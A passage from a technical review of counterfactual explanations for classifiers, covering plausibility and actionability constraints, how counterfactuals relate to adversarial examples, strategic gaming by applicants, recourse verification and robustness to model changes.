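A mixed-integer solver can keep the counterfactual near the data and still prove that no closer plausible one exists. An isolation forest makes this easy for tree ensembles. Its trees split the data at random, so an unusual input is soon separated from the rest and has a short path. Let zₜₗ be 1 if x′ ends in leaf l of isolation tree t, let Lₜₗ be the length of the path to that leaf, and let T be the number of trees. The constraint is

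(1/T) Σₜ Σₗ Lₜₗ zₜₗ ≥ H.

The input ends in one leaf of each tree, so the left-hand side is the input's average path length. H is the shortest average that counts as plausible. Describing the isolation forest adds constraints of the same kind as those for the model, which makes the problem larger.

Parmentier and Vidal used the depth of the leaf as the path length. When a leaf contains several training examples, Khouna and colleagues add to its depth the number of further random splits that would typically separate them. For example, a leaf at depth 4 with ten examples has a path length of about 7.7.

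Another measure, the local outlier factor (LOF), compares the density of data around an input with the density around its neighbours. With one neighbour, the definition simplifies to

LOF(x′) = max(1, d(x′, a) / r(a)),

where a is the training example closest to x′ and r(a) is the distance from a to its own nearest neighbour. If r(a) is 2 and x′ is 3 away from a, the factor is 1.5. A limit of 1.5 therefore lets the counterfactual stray further from an example in a sparse region than from one in a dense region.

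DACE (Kanamori et al., 2020) adds this one-neighbour factor to the objective as a penalty. This encourages plausible answers but doesn't guarantee them, and someone has to choose the penalty's weight. DACE works for linear models and tree ensembles. In *Manifold-Aligned Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks*, Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2024) turned the factor into a constraint that works with any number of neighbours and any model that a mixed-integer solver can handle. The constraint needs n(k + 1) extra 0-1 variables for n training examples and k neighbours (110,000 for 10,000 examples and ten neighbours), but only n if k is 1.

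For a large neural network, this is too many. Tsiourvas and colleagues therefore divide the inputs into regions according to which units are on or off. Within each region, the score is linear. They search only the five regions whose training examples of the wanted class are closest to the original input. They prove that the probability of missing the best region falls exponentially as the number of regions searched grows, but the answer is no longer certified as the best in the whole input space.

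They tested six-layer networks on 20 people from each of three datasets, limiting each search to 60 seconds. The table gives the results for census income. The full search is the method of Mohammadi and colleagues, and the last row gives the results for the nearest real example with the wanted class.

| Method | Units per layer | L2 distance | Outliers | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | 50 | 1.90 | 40% | 60 |
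| Five regions | 50 | 0.36 | 35% | 0.7 |
| Five regions, LOF constraint | 50 | 0.44 | 20% | 0.8 |
| Full search | 200 | none found | – | 60 |
| Five regions | 200 | 0.48 | 20% | 14.9 |
| Five regions, LOF constraint | 200 | 0.54 | 10% | 20.2 |
| Nearest real example | 200 | 0.61 | 15% | 0.5 |

The full search did badly because it ran out of time, so its distance is for the best answer it had found by then. On the larger network, the constraint halved the share of outliers, but this was a drop from four of 20 people to two. Some outliers remained because the constraint used one neighbour while the final test used more. The test is also strict, since it rejected 15% of the real examples. On the other two datasets, the search through five regions produced no outliers even without the constraint, so adding it had no measured benefit and increased the distance by 5% to 20%.

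Restricting the search to these regions also addresses the problem that Laugel and colleagues described. The score is linear within a region, so a straight line from the counterfactual to the region's training example never leaves the wanted class. If the model classifies that example correctly, the counterfactual is justified. This also holds for tree ensembles when a method such as LIRE searches only boxes that contain training data, because every input in a box gets the same class.

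### Changes a person can make

A plausible counterfactual can still be useless as advice. Plenty of 30-year-olds get loans, but a 50-year-old can't become one. Actionability constraints compare x′ with x, whereas plausibility constraints compare it with the data. The simplest are

x′ⱼ = xⱼ for a feature that the person cannot change, and x′ⱼ ≥ xⱼ for one that can only increase.

Parmentier and Vidal used the first for sex and the second for age. A solver can combine these with constraints between features, such as the earlier one that rules out being both married and single. If feature 1 implies feature 2, as having a mortgage implies owning a home, the constraint is x′₂ ≥ x′₁.

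Some changes take time or depend on others. Let g be 1 if a person has a degree and 0 if not, and let a be her age. If a degree takes at least three years and nobody can lose one, the constraints are

a′ − a ≥ 3(g′ − g) and g′ ≥ g.

If the solver recommends a degree, it must now also add three years to her age, and the higher age might itself affect the decision. These constraints don't capture that a degree is likely to raise her income. Capturing that requires a model of cause and effect, such as the matrix Kanamori and colleagues used to order changes. Khouna and colleagues leave more general causal models to future work.

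Whether to use such constraints depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants advice can't use the fact that a different race would have changed the decision, but someone who wants to contest the decision needs to know it. A solver cannot find that explanation if race is held fixed. Russell's explanation for the law student exposed the model's bias only because race was free to change.

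### What realism costs, and what it can hide

Parmentier and Vidal measured how much their isolation-forest constraint increased the cost of the smallest change.

| Dataset | Plausible without the constraint | Average cost without | Average cost with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Online news | 100% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Census income | 55% | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Students | 40% | 1.18 | 1.63 |
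| Phishing | 35% | 0.78 | 2.40 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 25% | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| German credit | 25% | 0.09 | 1.13 |
| Credit cards | 0% | 0.03 | 0.56 |

On the credit-card data, the plausible change was almost 19 times as large as the smallest one. Parmentier and Vidal reject the idea of a trade-off here, because a nearby but misleading target does not help anyone reach a goal. Their argument is convincing for advice, as long as the plausibility test is accurate for the person being advised. But a threshold that rejects 10% of real examples also rules out some situations in which real people were approved, and an applicant with an unusual background may be closest to one of those.

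The more serious objection is that a plausible explanation may describe the data instead of the model. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an image of a handwritten 9 that had to be altered so that a classifier would read it as a 7. Wachter and colleagues' method returned an image almost identical to the original, a second method returned one that looked like an adversarial example, and a third, which used a generative model, returned a much more convincing 7. The classifier was very confident that all three were 7s. Someone who saw only the convincing one might conclude that the classifier had learned what a 7 looks like, even though the shape may have come from the generative model.

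Altmeyer and colleagues therefore want counterfactuals to be faithful, meaning consistent with what the model has learned about the wanted class. To measure this, they start from random inputs and use the model's gradients to generate examples that it strongly associates with that class. The closer a counterfactual is to these examples, the more faithful it is. Their method, ECCCo, looks for counterfactuals that are only as plausible as the model allows, so explanations of a poor model should look implausible. ECCCo needs gradients, so it can't be used on tree ensembles.

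An isolation-forest or LOF constraint is less likely to mislead in this way than a generative model, because it only excludes inputs and doesn't draw new ones. But it narrows the certificate to plausible inputs. The solver proves that no closer plausible input gets the wanted class, but closer implausible ones may well exist. An honest applicant can ignore them, but an attacker who can enter any values on the form can't be expected to. A bank can check for them by running the solver once with the constraint and once without. On the credit-card data, decisions would seem hard to change with the constraint, but without it a change about a twentieth of the size would be enough.

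## Is an adversarial example a counterfactual explanation under another name?

When a solver returns the closest input that a model puts in another class, nothing about that input marks it as an attack or an explanation. Researchers have disagreed since 2017 about whether the two differ at all. The answer matters to a bank that wants to know whether the closest approved application gives a rejected applicant advice or a way to cheat.

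### The argument that they are the same

Wachter and colleagues called an attack a counterfactual by another name while discussing DeepFool. DeepFool defines an adversarial perturbation as the smallest change to an image that changes its predicted class. This definition does not require the new class to be wrong, so with the right distance measure it also describes a counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues cautioned that attacks usually make small changes to many variables, which people find hard to interpret. They added that the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they may not describe a possible world.

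Browne and Swift accept the equivalence and reject both reservations. Some attacks make the sparsest possible change, to a single pixel that anyone can see, yet the result explains nothing. Altered images can also exist in the physical world, since researchers have printed them, photographed them with poor cameras and still fooled the classifier.

Browne and Swift distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples by what the features mean to people. An applicant knows what income is, so she can understand an explanation that mentions it. Saying that a hiring decision would have changed with the applicant's race is also a real explanation, even though it gives a reason to disregard the decision. But saying that a network labelled a picture "building" because of the redness of one pixel helps nobody. To explain an image classifier, researchers would have to find out what its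 hidden units stand for. Browne and Swift imagine explaining that a network would have labelled a picture "car" if the output of a unit that responds to hubcaps had been 0.87 instead of 0.32. Few real units are so easy to interpret, and one that researchers have examined responds to cats, foxes and cars.

Attacks on robust image classifiers complicate this account because they produce recognisable changes that can serve as counterfactuals, as *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) notes. A pixel means equally little whether or not the classifier is robust, so the meaning of the input features can't be the whole difference between adversarial examples and counterfactuals. Browne and Swift could reply that robust training gives the network more meaningful internal features, which is close to what they asked for.

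The view that attacks are a kind of counterfactual is still common. For example, the survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) states that adversarial perturbations can be considered counterfactuals.

### Different aims

Other researchers distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations by purpose. In *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018), Mc Grath, Costabello and colleagues write that adversarial examples are designed to flip a decision "rather than explaining it". *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) also lists intent as one difference. Verma and colleagues say the terms are not interchangeable, although the optimisation problems are similar. Attackers often go far past the decision boundary to make the model confidently wrong, and they rarely care whether a person could carry out the change.

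Distinguishing the two by aim describes most of the research accurately, but Freiesleben argues that it can't serve as a definition because the aims overlap. An attacker may want a realistic input because it is harder to detect. An applicant may want a counterfactual to deceive the bank, and will then prefer changes that nobody notices. If intention were the criterion, the same input could be an explanation when the applicant uses it and an attack when someone else does. Freiesleben wants a criterion that doesn't depend on who is asking. One can question that demand, since whether a payment is a gift or a bribe does depend on intention.

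He makes a similar objection to Browne and Swift. If meaning were the only difference, he argues, researchers who attack models with meaningful tabular features could use counterfactual methods, yet Ballet and colleagues developed their own attack on credit data. This objection is weaker, because the attack's main novelty was its distance measure, and Browne and Swift do not think the distance measure makes a fundamental difference.

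### The perfect classifier

Freiesleben's own criterion is whether the model is wrong about the changed input. He supports it with a thought experiment, which has the following steps:

1. An adversarial example is an input that the model assigns to a class other than its true label.
2. Imagine an image classifier that returns the true label of every image that has one.
3. By steps 1 and 2, this classifier has no adversarial examples.
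4. It still assigns different images to different classes. For an image of a 3, there is a closest image that it classifies as something else, perhaps a 9 that looks similar.
5. That 9 is a counterfactual for the 3.
6. Some counterfactuals are therefore not adversarial examples, so the two concepts differ.

The argument depends mainly on step 1. Someone who defines an attack by the changed prediction alone, as DeepFool does, can say that the 9 is an adversarial example even for a perfect classifier. Freiesleben replies that nobody would call a correctly classified input adversarial, because it offers no way to attack the system.

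Published formulas for attacks do not contain Freiesleben's condition. Kantchelian and colleagues require only that the class change. Tjeng and colleagues use the true label of the original input, not that of the perturbed one. Both formulas rely on the assumption that a small change leaves the true label as it was. If the model classified x correctly and x′ has the same true label, any change of class is a mistake. For the perfect classifier, this assumption is false for every class-changing image that has a true label. It therefore seems best to read these formulas as shorthand for Freiesleben's definition that works when the assumption holds.

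### Closeness

Freiesleben also proposes a second, less important difference. An adversarial example only has to be near the original input, while a counterfactual has to be as close as possible. Attackers can gain from going further, since inputs well past the decision boundary are more likely to fool other models too. An explanation that goes further than necessary can mislead. Suppose a woman is refused a loan, and two changed versions of her application would both be approved. The versions are identical except that the more distant one also changes her gender to male. The model ignores gender, but if she saw only that version, she would think her gender had counted against her.

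Let y(x′) be the true label of x′, and let ε be the largest distance the attacker accepts. Freiesleben's definitions are:

- x′ is a counterfactual if f(x′) ≠ f(x) and no other input with f(x′) ≠ f(x) is closer to x.
- x′ is adversarial if f(x′) ≠ f(x), d(x, x′) < ε and f(x′) ≠ y(x′).

A counterfactual explanation is then a way of presenting a counterfactual so that a person can understand it. In his account, Browne and Swift's concern with meaning therefore still applies, but to the presentation rather than to the input itself.

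*Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2024) keeps the condition about the true label but does not require exact minimality. It uses "recourse" for any input within ε that changes the class, so every adversarial example counts as recourse. The table compares the two sets of definitions for these inputs.

| Changed input | Freiesleben | Leemann and colleagues |
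|---|---|---|
| Closest, model wrong | counterfactual and adversarial | adversarial recourse |
| Closest, model right | counterfactual only | non-adversarial recourse |
| Slightly further, model wrong | adversarial only | adversarial recourse |
| Slightly further, model right | neither | non-adversarial recourse |

According to *Counterfactual Training*, Freiesleben shows that adversarial examples are the counterfactuals that the model misclassifies. This summary fits the last column better than it fits his formal definitions, although he too describes adversarial inputs as special cases of "more distal" counterfactuals.

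### Does a counterfactual have to be the closest?

Exact minimality is hard to achieve. Freiesleben says that a counterfactual exists whenever some input gets a different class, but this can be false when features vary continuously. In the earlier tree example, no smallest change takes x₁ from 3 to below 1. If a solver stops before closing its gap, we don't know whether its best x′ is a counterfactual. Gradient methods never prove minimality, either, so much of what researchers call counterfactuals might not meet this condition.

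Suppose a bank tells an applicant that she needs an income of £45,001 when £45,000 would be enough. By Freiesleben's definition this is not a counterfactual, but it would hardly mislead her. His gender example supports the weaker condition that no changed feature could return to its original value without losing the new decision. An income of £45,001 meets this condition, while the unnecessary change of gender does not. But £60,000 meets it too, so the size of the change also needs a limit. A solver can guarantee one by proving that the change it found is, say, at most 1% larger than the smallest possible change.

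Published definitions disagree on whether a counterfactual explanation must be as close as possible to the original input. *Weak Robust Compatibility Between Learning Algorithms and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Algorithms* (2024) defines it as the minimal perturbation that changes the class, while *Overlap Number of Balls Model-Agnostic CounterFactuals (ONB-MACF)* (2024) only requires the distance to be below some small bound. Wachter and colleagues consider the closest world ideal but think that several close ones may often be more helpful. Freiesleben treats closeness as the less essential condition, because an input that is nearly the closest may still give a relevant explanation.

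### Inputs without a true label

Under Freiesleben's definition, only inputs with a true label can be adversarial. An input may lack one because experts disagree about it or because it is unrealistic. He illustrates the second reason with a model that uses salary and number of pets to decide whether to grant a loan. A negative number of pets is meaningless, and five million pets is unrealistic. A salary of €29,000 with four pets is realistic even if no such person appears in the training data.

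An applicant who entered five million pets and got the loan would have fooled the bank, but Freiesleben's definition doesn't count her application as adversarial if it has no true label. Adding a label such as "not a valid application" could fix this, because approving such an input would then be a mistake. It doesn't help when experts disagree about how to label a realistic input.

Browne and Swift raise a more general problem. Whether an image shows a 6 doesn't depend on the model's prediction, but a bank that uses a model to allocate loans decides who gets one. They conclude that such decisions have no independent ground truth. Taken literally, this would mean that nobody could produce an adversarial loan application in Freiesleben's sense. The claim goes too far for loans, because a borrower either repays or defaults, although the bank never finds out what a rejected applicant would have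 done. It is more convincing for decisions with no later outcome to check, such as who deserves a prize.

### Two extra pets or a higher income

The loan model from the first section would have approved the rejected applicant if her income had been £15,000 higher or if she had owned two pets. Only the higher income could change whether she would repay, because owning pets doesn't make anyone more able to repay a loan.

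What the changed application shows also depends on how she came to submit it. The table lists four things she could do.

| What she does | Changed entry | Effect on her ability to repay |
|---|---|---|
| Earns £15,000 more | income | improves |
| Falsely claims £15,000 more | income | none |
| Gets two pets | pets | none, or slightly worse |
| Falsely claims two pets | pets | none |

The four actions produce only two changed inputs, and the solver has no information about whether an entry is true. Suppose the true label belongs to the list of entries, as in Freiesleben's formal definition, and that people with an income of £45,000 and two open loans usually repay. The model is then right to approve that list, so inventing the salary does not produce an adversarial example, even though a bank would consider it fraud. If the true label belongs to the applicant instead, the false salary makes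 the model wrong about her, just as the false pets do.

Freiesleben distinguishes between changing a model's input and changing the world. He points out that an applicant who works for years to reach the recommended salary may be rejected again because she is older by then, or because the bank has a new model. But his definition of an adversarial input uses only x′ and its label, which are not enough to distinguish a real raise from an invented one.

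Research on strategic classification, which studies how people adapt to a decision rule, makes this separation. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) call a response an improvement if it makes the true outcome better and gaming if it changes only the prediction. By this definition, the last three actions in the table are gaming. *Strategic Classification* (2015) uses "gaming" more narrowly, for methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" but give an unintended advantage, so the term covers getting two pets but not lying about having them.

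The applicant can also game the model without causing a misclassification. Suppose she would have repaid the loan, so the model was wrong to reject her. If she now claims to have two pets and gets the loan, she has gamed the model, since her ability to repay hasn't changed, but its decision is now correct. Miller and colleagues note that the word "gaming" often carries a moral judgement, usually from the point of view of whoever runs the system. They cite the argument that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to gain some control over a decision rule.

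### Why the difference is causal

Miller and colleagues describe a software company that scores job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, an applicant who contributes more will improve. But if good programmers just tend to contribute more, she can raise her score this way without becoming more skilled. The company may see the same correlation in both cases. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) points out that a model's inputs always cause its prediction, whereas the true outcome may cause those inputs or share a cause with them.

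It isn't enough to check whether the model uses causal features. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, a feature X raises the true outcome Y, which in turn raises a feature Z, and the model scores people only on Z. One can think of X as study, Y as skill and Z as contributions. A person who changes X by a and Z by b gains b points, at a cost of

½(c₁₁a² + 2c₁₂ab + c₂₂b²), where c₁₁c₂₂ − c₁₂² = 1.

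Her best response is a = −c₁₂ and b = c₁₁. If c₁₁ = 1, c₁₂ = −0.5 and c₂₂ = 1.25, she raises X by 0.5 and Z by 1. The model never sees how much she studies, but her skill still rises by 0.5 because a negative c₁₂ makes it easier to change both features together than to change Z alone. If c₁₂ were zero, she would change only Z, which is pure gaming.

Miller and colleagues proved that designing classifiers that encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering the causal structure behind the data, because a general method for the first task would also solve the second. *Gaming Helps!* (2020) uses people's responses to learn about this structure. For example, if applicants started buying pets but defaulted as often as before, the bank would learn that pets don't help people repay.

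### Why a solver cannot require a mistake

To search only for adversarial examples in Freiesleben's sense, a solver would need the constraint

f(x′) ≠ y(x′).

Linear constraints can describe f if it is a tree ensemble or a ReLU network, but the true label y has no formula, and people usually supply it one input at a time. If a bank had a formula for y, it would use that instead of the model, and there would be no mistakes to find.

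The bank could train a second model g as a substitute for y and look for an application that f approves and g rejects. A mixed-integer solver could handle both models at once, but it would return any input on which they disagree, including those where g is wrong.

Freiesleben suggests using causal knowledge instead. An adversarial input would then be one that alters the prediction through a small change to causally irrelevant features. For the loan model, this is easy to write as constraints that fix income and open loans and let only the number of pets change. However, someone has to know which features are irrelevant, and Freiesleben doubts that causal models are the right way to describe individual pixels.

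In practice, attack research relies on a small budget to keep the true label the same. This fails if the budget is too large, as in Sharif and colleagues' experiment, and can fail even with a very small budget if x is close to the true boundary. For example, if an applicant can almost afford the repayments, a genuine £1,000 rise in income may change whether they repay.

Freiesleben says that image attacks cause misclassification "more or less by accident". Training images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and images of different classes are far apart. The model is therefore likely to be unreliable on the nearest input of another class. Tabular data has fewer features with simpler dependencies, and counterfactual methods often add constraints that keep x′ near the data, so the same formula produces fewer mistakes.

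Those realism constraints stand in for the opposite condition, that the model be right about x′. Leemann and colleagues reason that on realistic inputs, any suitable model should agree with the true label more often than chance. That guarantee is weak, since an applicant with two pets is realistic and a realism constraint would not exclude her. Freiesleben even thinks that the dangerous adversarial examples are realistic inputs that happen to be missing from the training data.

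*Generative Example-Based Explanations* (2024) uses a similar criterion. Its definitions of the two differ only in fidelity, which should be high for counterfactuals and low for adversarial examples. If fidelity means resemblance to real data, as it usually does for generative models, a convincing forged application would count as a counterfactual.

### When experts make the final decision

Leemann and colleagues tested how often recourse also changes the true label. They consider a bank where human experts make the final decision and use a model only for advice. An applicant who follows recommendations based on the model alone may change the model's prediction and still be rejected by the experts, so the bank should look for non-adversarial recourse.

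The researchers used data on law students, German credit, home loans and reoffending. They had no real experts available, so they simulated them by having the five most similar cases in a separate part of the data vote on each input's true label, with similarity based on a subset of the features. They then compared three recourse methods (Wachter and colleagues' gradient search, DiCE, and Ustun and colleagues' integer programme) with three attacks (DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and PGD, which maximises the loss within a limit on the size of the change). If the simulated experts still said no, the applicant went 10% further in the same direction, up to five times, by which point the change was 1.6 times its original size.

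On neural networks, DiCE and PGD usually convinced the experts most often. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack often did better than Wachter and colleagues' method, which was designed to produce explanations. A method's origin in attack research therefore poorly predicted whether its results were adversarial.

The attacks usually made larger changes, and Leemann and colleagues think this is why they did well. The smallest change ends just past the model's boundary, while the experts' boundary may be a little further on. An exact solver that minimises distance would be especially prone to this problem. Freiesleben's closeness condition makes a counterfactual more likely to be adversarial too, unless the bank asks for a margin beyond the model's threshold.

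The quality of the model mattered more than the choice of distance. Leemann and colleagues derived feature weights meant to steer the change towards features that affect the true label, but these helped only slightly. When they flipped a quarter of the training labels for a logistic regression model, its accuracy fell by only 1.5% to 5%, yet its recourse became clearly more adversarial. Adversarial training helped substantially on the law-school data and less on the other datasets. These results agree with the perfect-classifier argument that adversarial examples disappear once the model always predicts the true label.

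The simulated experts judged only the entries, so a false income would have convinced them as easily as a real one. The experiment can therefore detect changes to irrelevant features, such as extra pets, but not lies about relevant ones.

*Counterfactual Training*, from January 2026, makes a different distinction, based on the model's confidence. During training, it runs a gradient search from an input towards a chosen class. It treats an input as a counterfactual once the model's probability for that class reaches a set threshold, and it takes its adversarial examples from inputs in the same search that have not yet reached the threshold. This is convenient for training because no expert has to judge the changed inputs. But by this standard, a loan application changed to claim more pets would count as a counterfactual if the change made the model confident enough.

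## What have explanation methods taken from attack and verification research?

Early explanation methods mostly assumed that some useful change existed and searched for it. Later methods borrowed two things from verification research: proofs that no change within reach alters a decision, and the practice of testing an answer against the worst case. Such a proof reassures a model's owner when the changes are those an attacker could make, but for a rejected loan applicant it means that nothing she can do will get her the loan.

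### Proving that a person has no recourse

Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, use the term recourse verification for checking whether any permitted change, however difficult, leads to approval. Most recourse methods look for the change that is easiest to make. Verification returns a change that works, a proof that none does, or a report that the search was incomplete. Ustun and colleagues' integer programme could already prove that no change works, but only for linear classifiers and for constraints that treat each feature separately.

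Kothari and colleagues illustrate the problem with 150 invented borrowers and two yes-or-no features, neither of which can go from yes back to no.

| Applied before | 60 or older | Repaid | Did not repay | Most accurate decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 25 | 10 | approve |
| no | yes | 25 | 11 | approve |
| yes | no | 25 | 12 | approve |
| yes | yes | 15 | 27 | reject |

The most accurate classifier rejects only the 42 people in the last row. They can't move to another row, so none of them has recourse, including the 15 who repaid.

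For real data, a mixed-integer solver lists every combination of feature values that a person could reach, and the bank runs its model on each one. If the model rejects them all, the person has no recourse. This works for any kind of model because it needs only the model's predictions, and the same list can be used for many models. The lists grow exponentially with the number of features, so the solver splits the features into groups with no constraints between them. Two groups with 100 combinations each then require 200 solver results instead of 10,000. The method works only for features with a finite number of values.

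The table gives the share of rejected people who had no recourse in three credit datasets.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home loans | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

On the home-loan data, the forest and the boosted trees predicted about equally well, so a lender could have spared many people a rejection they had no way to reverse by choosing the boosted trees.

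These shares are probably too low, because Kothari and colleagues used only constraints that hold for everyone, such as the fact that people get older as their account history grows. Further constraints on a person can only remove options, so a proof that she has no recourse still holds, but someone whom the audit clears may have no recourse in practice. Constraints that link features matter most. With only simple limits on single features, about 99% of the people whom logistic regression rejected on the home-loan data seemed to have recourse.

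Ordinary recourse methods are unreliable for this purpose. For the same model, Ustun and colleagues' method recommended an impossible action to 41% of the rejected people. DiCE did so for 34% and found no action for another 21% who did have recourse.

A bank can sometimes show that an applicant has recourse without searching. Suppose 1,000 past borrowers repaid their loans, and 30 of them had feature values that the applicant could reach. A model that rejects every combination within her reach wrongly rejects at least those 30, or 3% of good borrowers. Any model that wrongly rejects fewer than 3% therefore gives her recourse.

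### People who are not in the data

Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, look for whole regions without recourse, because checking everyone in a dataset doesn't reveal what will happen to people who apply later. For a linear classifier, their solver finds the largest box of feature values in which nobody can change the decision.

The proof uses Farkas' lemma, by which a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some non-negative combination of them adds up to a contradiction. For example, if an applicant's score s can rise to at most 3 and approval requires at least 5, the inequalities are s ≤ 3 and −s ≤ −5. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2, which is false. The solver chooses the box together with the multipliers that combine the inequalities into such a contradiction. The constraints are quadratic because they multiply the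 box's limits by these multipliers, and both are unknown, but the search still took less than five seconds on average.

Lawless and colleagues compared this with checking individual training examples. They divided the home-loan data into 155 groups by traits that people can't change. In 37% of the groups, every training example had recourse but some other possible member did not.

They also examined a sentencing risk score from Pennsylvania, which adds up points for 37 features. They needed only the published formula, not data about defendants. Two groups, defined by age and sex alone, could never be rated low-risk, whatever their members' criminal history. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025) report in *Responsiveness Verification* that the score predicts that every male defendant under 21, one of the two groups, will reoffend. Outside experts had audited the score several times without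 noticing this.

Cheon and colleagues replace the complete list of reachable inputs with a random sample, which also works for continuous features. If at least a fraction τ of the reachable inputs would change the decision, the chance that n random draws all miss them is at most (1 − τ)ⁿ. For τ = 1%, this bound falls below 5% after 299 draws.

They tested models that predict rearrest, using data on 29,400 defendants from New York State. Of the people predicted to reoffend, 17.3% had a fixed prediction by this standard, even if they could clear their record of earlier arrests and join more programmes. Most of these predictions could change when the researchers let age at release and history of drug abuse vary, so the model relied more on those features than on criminal history.

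A sample gives weaker evidence than a proof. A person needs only one reachable input that would change the decision, but the test can classify her as having no recourse even when up to 1% of her reachable inputs would do so. If she can reach a million inputs, that is up to 10,000.

Measuring the share of inputs that succeed as attacks can also make a safe simplification dangerous. Cheon and colleagues tried to choose an accurate detector of automated Twitter accounts that the accounts could not easily game. When they used a convex relaxation of the reachable inputs, the chosen detector appeared to have no gameable predictions, but the true figure was 57.1%. A relaxation keeps every reachable input, so it can't hide an attack from a solver that looks for a single success. It probably hid these attacks by adding many unreachable inputs, which diluted the share of successes.

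### Counterfactuals that survive small errors

Because a minimal counterfactual lies at the decision boundary, the bank may reject an applicant again if her pay rise turns out slightly smaller than advised. Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, look for the closest input that the model would still approve after any small disturbance s:

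minimise d(x, x′) subject to h(x′ + s) ≥ τ for every s with ‖s‖ ≤ ρ.

Here h is the model's score, τ is now the approval threshold, and ρ is the size of the largest disturbance. The condition holds for every disturbance s if it holds for the one that lowers the score most. This is therefore a min-max problem, in which the outer problem minimises the distance and the inner problem maximises the drop in score over s.

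For a linear classifier, the worst disturbance lowers the score by ρ‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* is the dual norm introduced earlier. The solver can add this amount to the shortfall. Suppose each feature in the earlier example, with weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), may be off by 0.1. The score can then fall by 0.12, which raises the shortfall from 1.2 to 1.32 and the smallest L1 change from 2.0 to 2.2.

Tree ensembles and neural networks have no such formula, and a solver can't handle a separate constraint for each of infinitely many disturbances. Maragno and colleagues therefore alternate between two problems. The first is to find the closest input that keeps the desired outcome under all the disturbances found so far. The second is to search for a new disturbance that reverses the outcome for this input and, if one is found, add it to the list. The second problem is an evasion attack with a fixed budget,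 except that it starts from the counterfactual and the goal is to get the applicant rejected.

Suppose a tree ensemble approves incomes from £45,000 to just under £48,000 and from £50,000 upwards. The gap comes from noise in the data. An applicant earns £30,000, and her future income may differ from the advised income by up to £2,000 either way.

| Round | Proposed income | Disturbance that breaks it | Resulting income |
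|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £45,000 | −£2,000 | £43,000 |
| 2 | £47,000 | +£2,000 | £49,000 |
| 3 | £52,000 | none | – |

In the second round, the model has to approve both the proposed income and the income £2,000 below it, and the lowest proposal that qualifies is £47,000. But if she earned £2,000 more than that, she would land in the gap. The third proposal is safe in both directions. The required rise has grown from £15,000 to £22,000, so adding a £2,000 margin to the first proposal would not have been enough. Each round considers only some of the disturbances, so its distance is a lower bound on the final distance. This is how the loop proves that no closer robust answer exists. The bank can also tell her that any income from £50,000 to £54,000 leads to approval.

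With trees, the loop can take very small steps because a tree's score changes in jumps. In the first round, every rejected income has an equally bad score, so the solver might return £44,999 instead of £43,000. The next proposal would then rise by only £1. Maragno and colleagues give an example in which such small steps go on forever. To prevent this, they replace the score in each rejecting leaf with one that falls as the distance from the leaf's edge grows, so that the solver returns the point deepest inside the leaf. They prove that the loop then stops after finitely many rounds, within a chosen tolerance. A ReLU network's score is already continuous, so it needs no replacement.

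For neural networks, they compared their method with an earlier one by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, which works only on differentiable models. The table gives the share of ten counterfactuals that withstood every disturbance with an L2 norm of up to ρ.

| Dataset and hidden units | Earlier, ρ = 0.1 | Maragno, ρ = 0.1 | Earlier, ρ = 0.2 | Maragno, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes, 50 | 80% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
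| Diabetes, 50 | 60% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Ionosphere, 10 | 70% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Ionosphere, 50 | 50% | 100% | 30% | 100% |

At least 90% of the earlier method's counterfactuals changed the decision when carried out exactly, so a test of exact validity would not have revealed the difference.

The guarantee can be slow to compute, because each new disturbance adds another copy of the model to the first problem. On the diabetes data, with features scaled from 0 to 1 and each allowed to be off by 0.05, the search took six seconds on average for a network with 100 hidden units. For a random forest with 100 trees, 13 of 20 searches reached the limit of 1,000 seconds, and for boosted trees with 100 trees, all 20 did. An unfinished search still returns counterfactuals that withstand smaller disturbances, which averaged 0.022 for the boosted trees.

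### Unmentioned features

A sparse counterfactual assumes that the features it omits stay the same. In the linear example, the smallest L1 change raises only feature 1. If feature 2 meanwhile falls by 0.5, the score drops by 0.15, and feature 1 must rise by another 0.25. For a linear classifier, a sparse counterfactual is no more fragile than any other on the boundary, since the same disturbance lowers every score by the same amount.

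According to Maragno and colleagues, Marco Virgolin and Saverio Fracaros treat these two sources of trouble separately. For features the person is changing, they look for the counterfactual whose setbacks take the least extra effort to repair. For features that should stay the same, they estimate a separate robustness score. Maragno and colleagues object that the person can make repairs only if given a second chance, which a deadline may rule out.

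### When the bank retrains its model

A person may follow the advice exactly and still be refused because the bank has changed its model. *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (Jiang, Lan and colleagues, 2023) applies the same loop to changes in the model. It allows every weight of a neural network to shift by up to δ. One mixed-integer problem finds the closest input that all the networks found so far classify as approved, and another finds the shifted network that gives this input the lowest score.

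Suppose a model approves an applicant if w times their income is at least £45,000, and w is now 1. If retraining could lower w to 0.95, the applicant needs an income of about £47,400 to be sure of approval afterwards.

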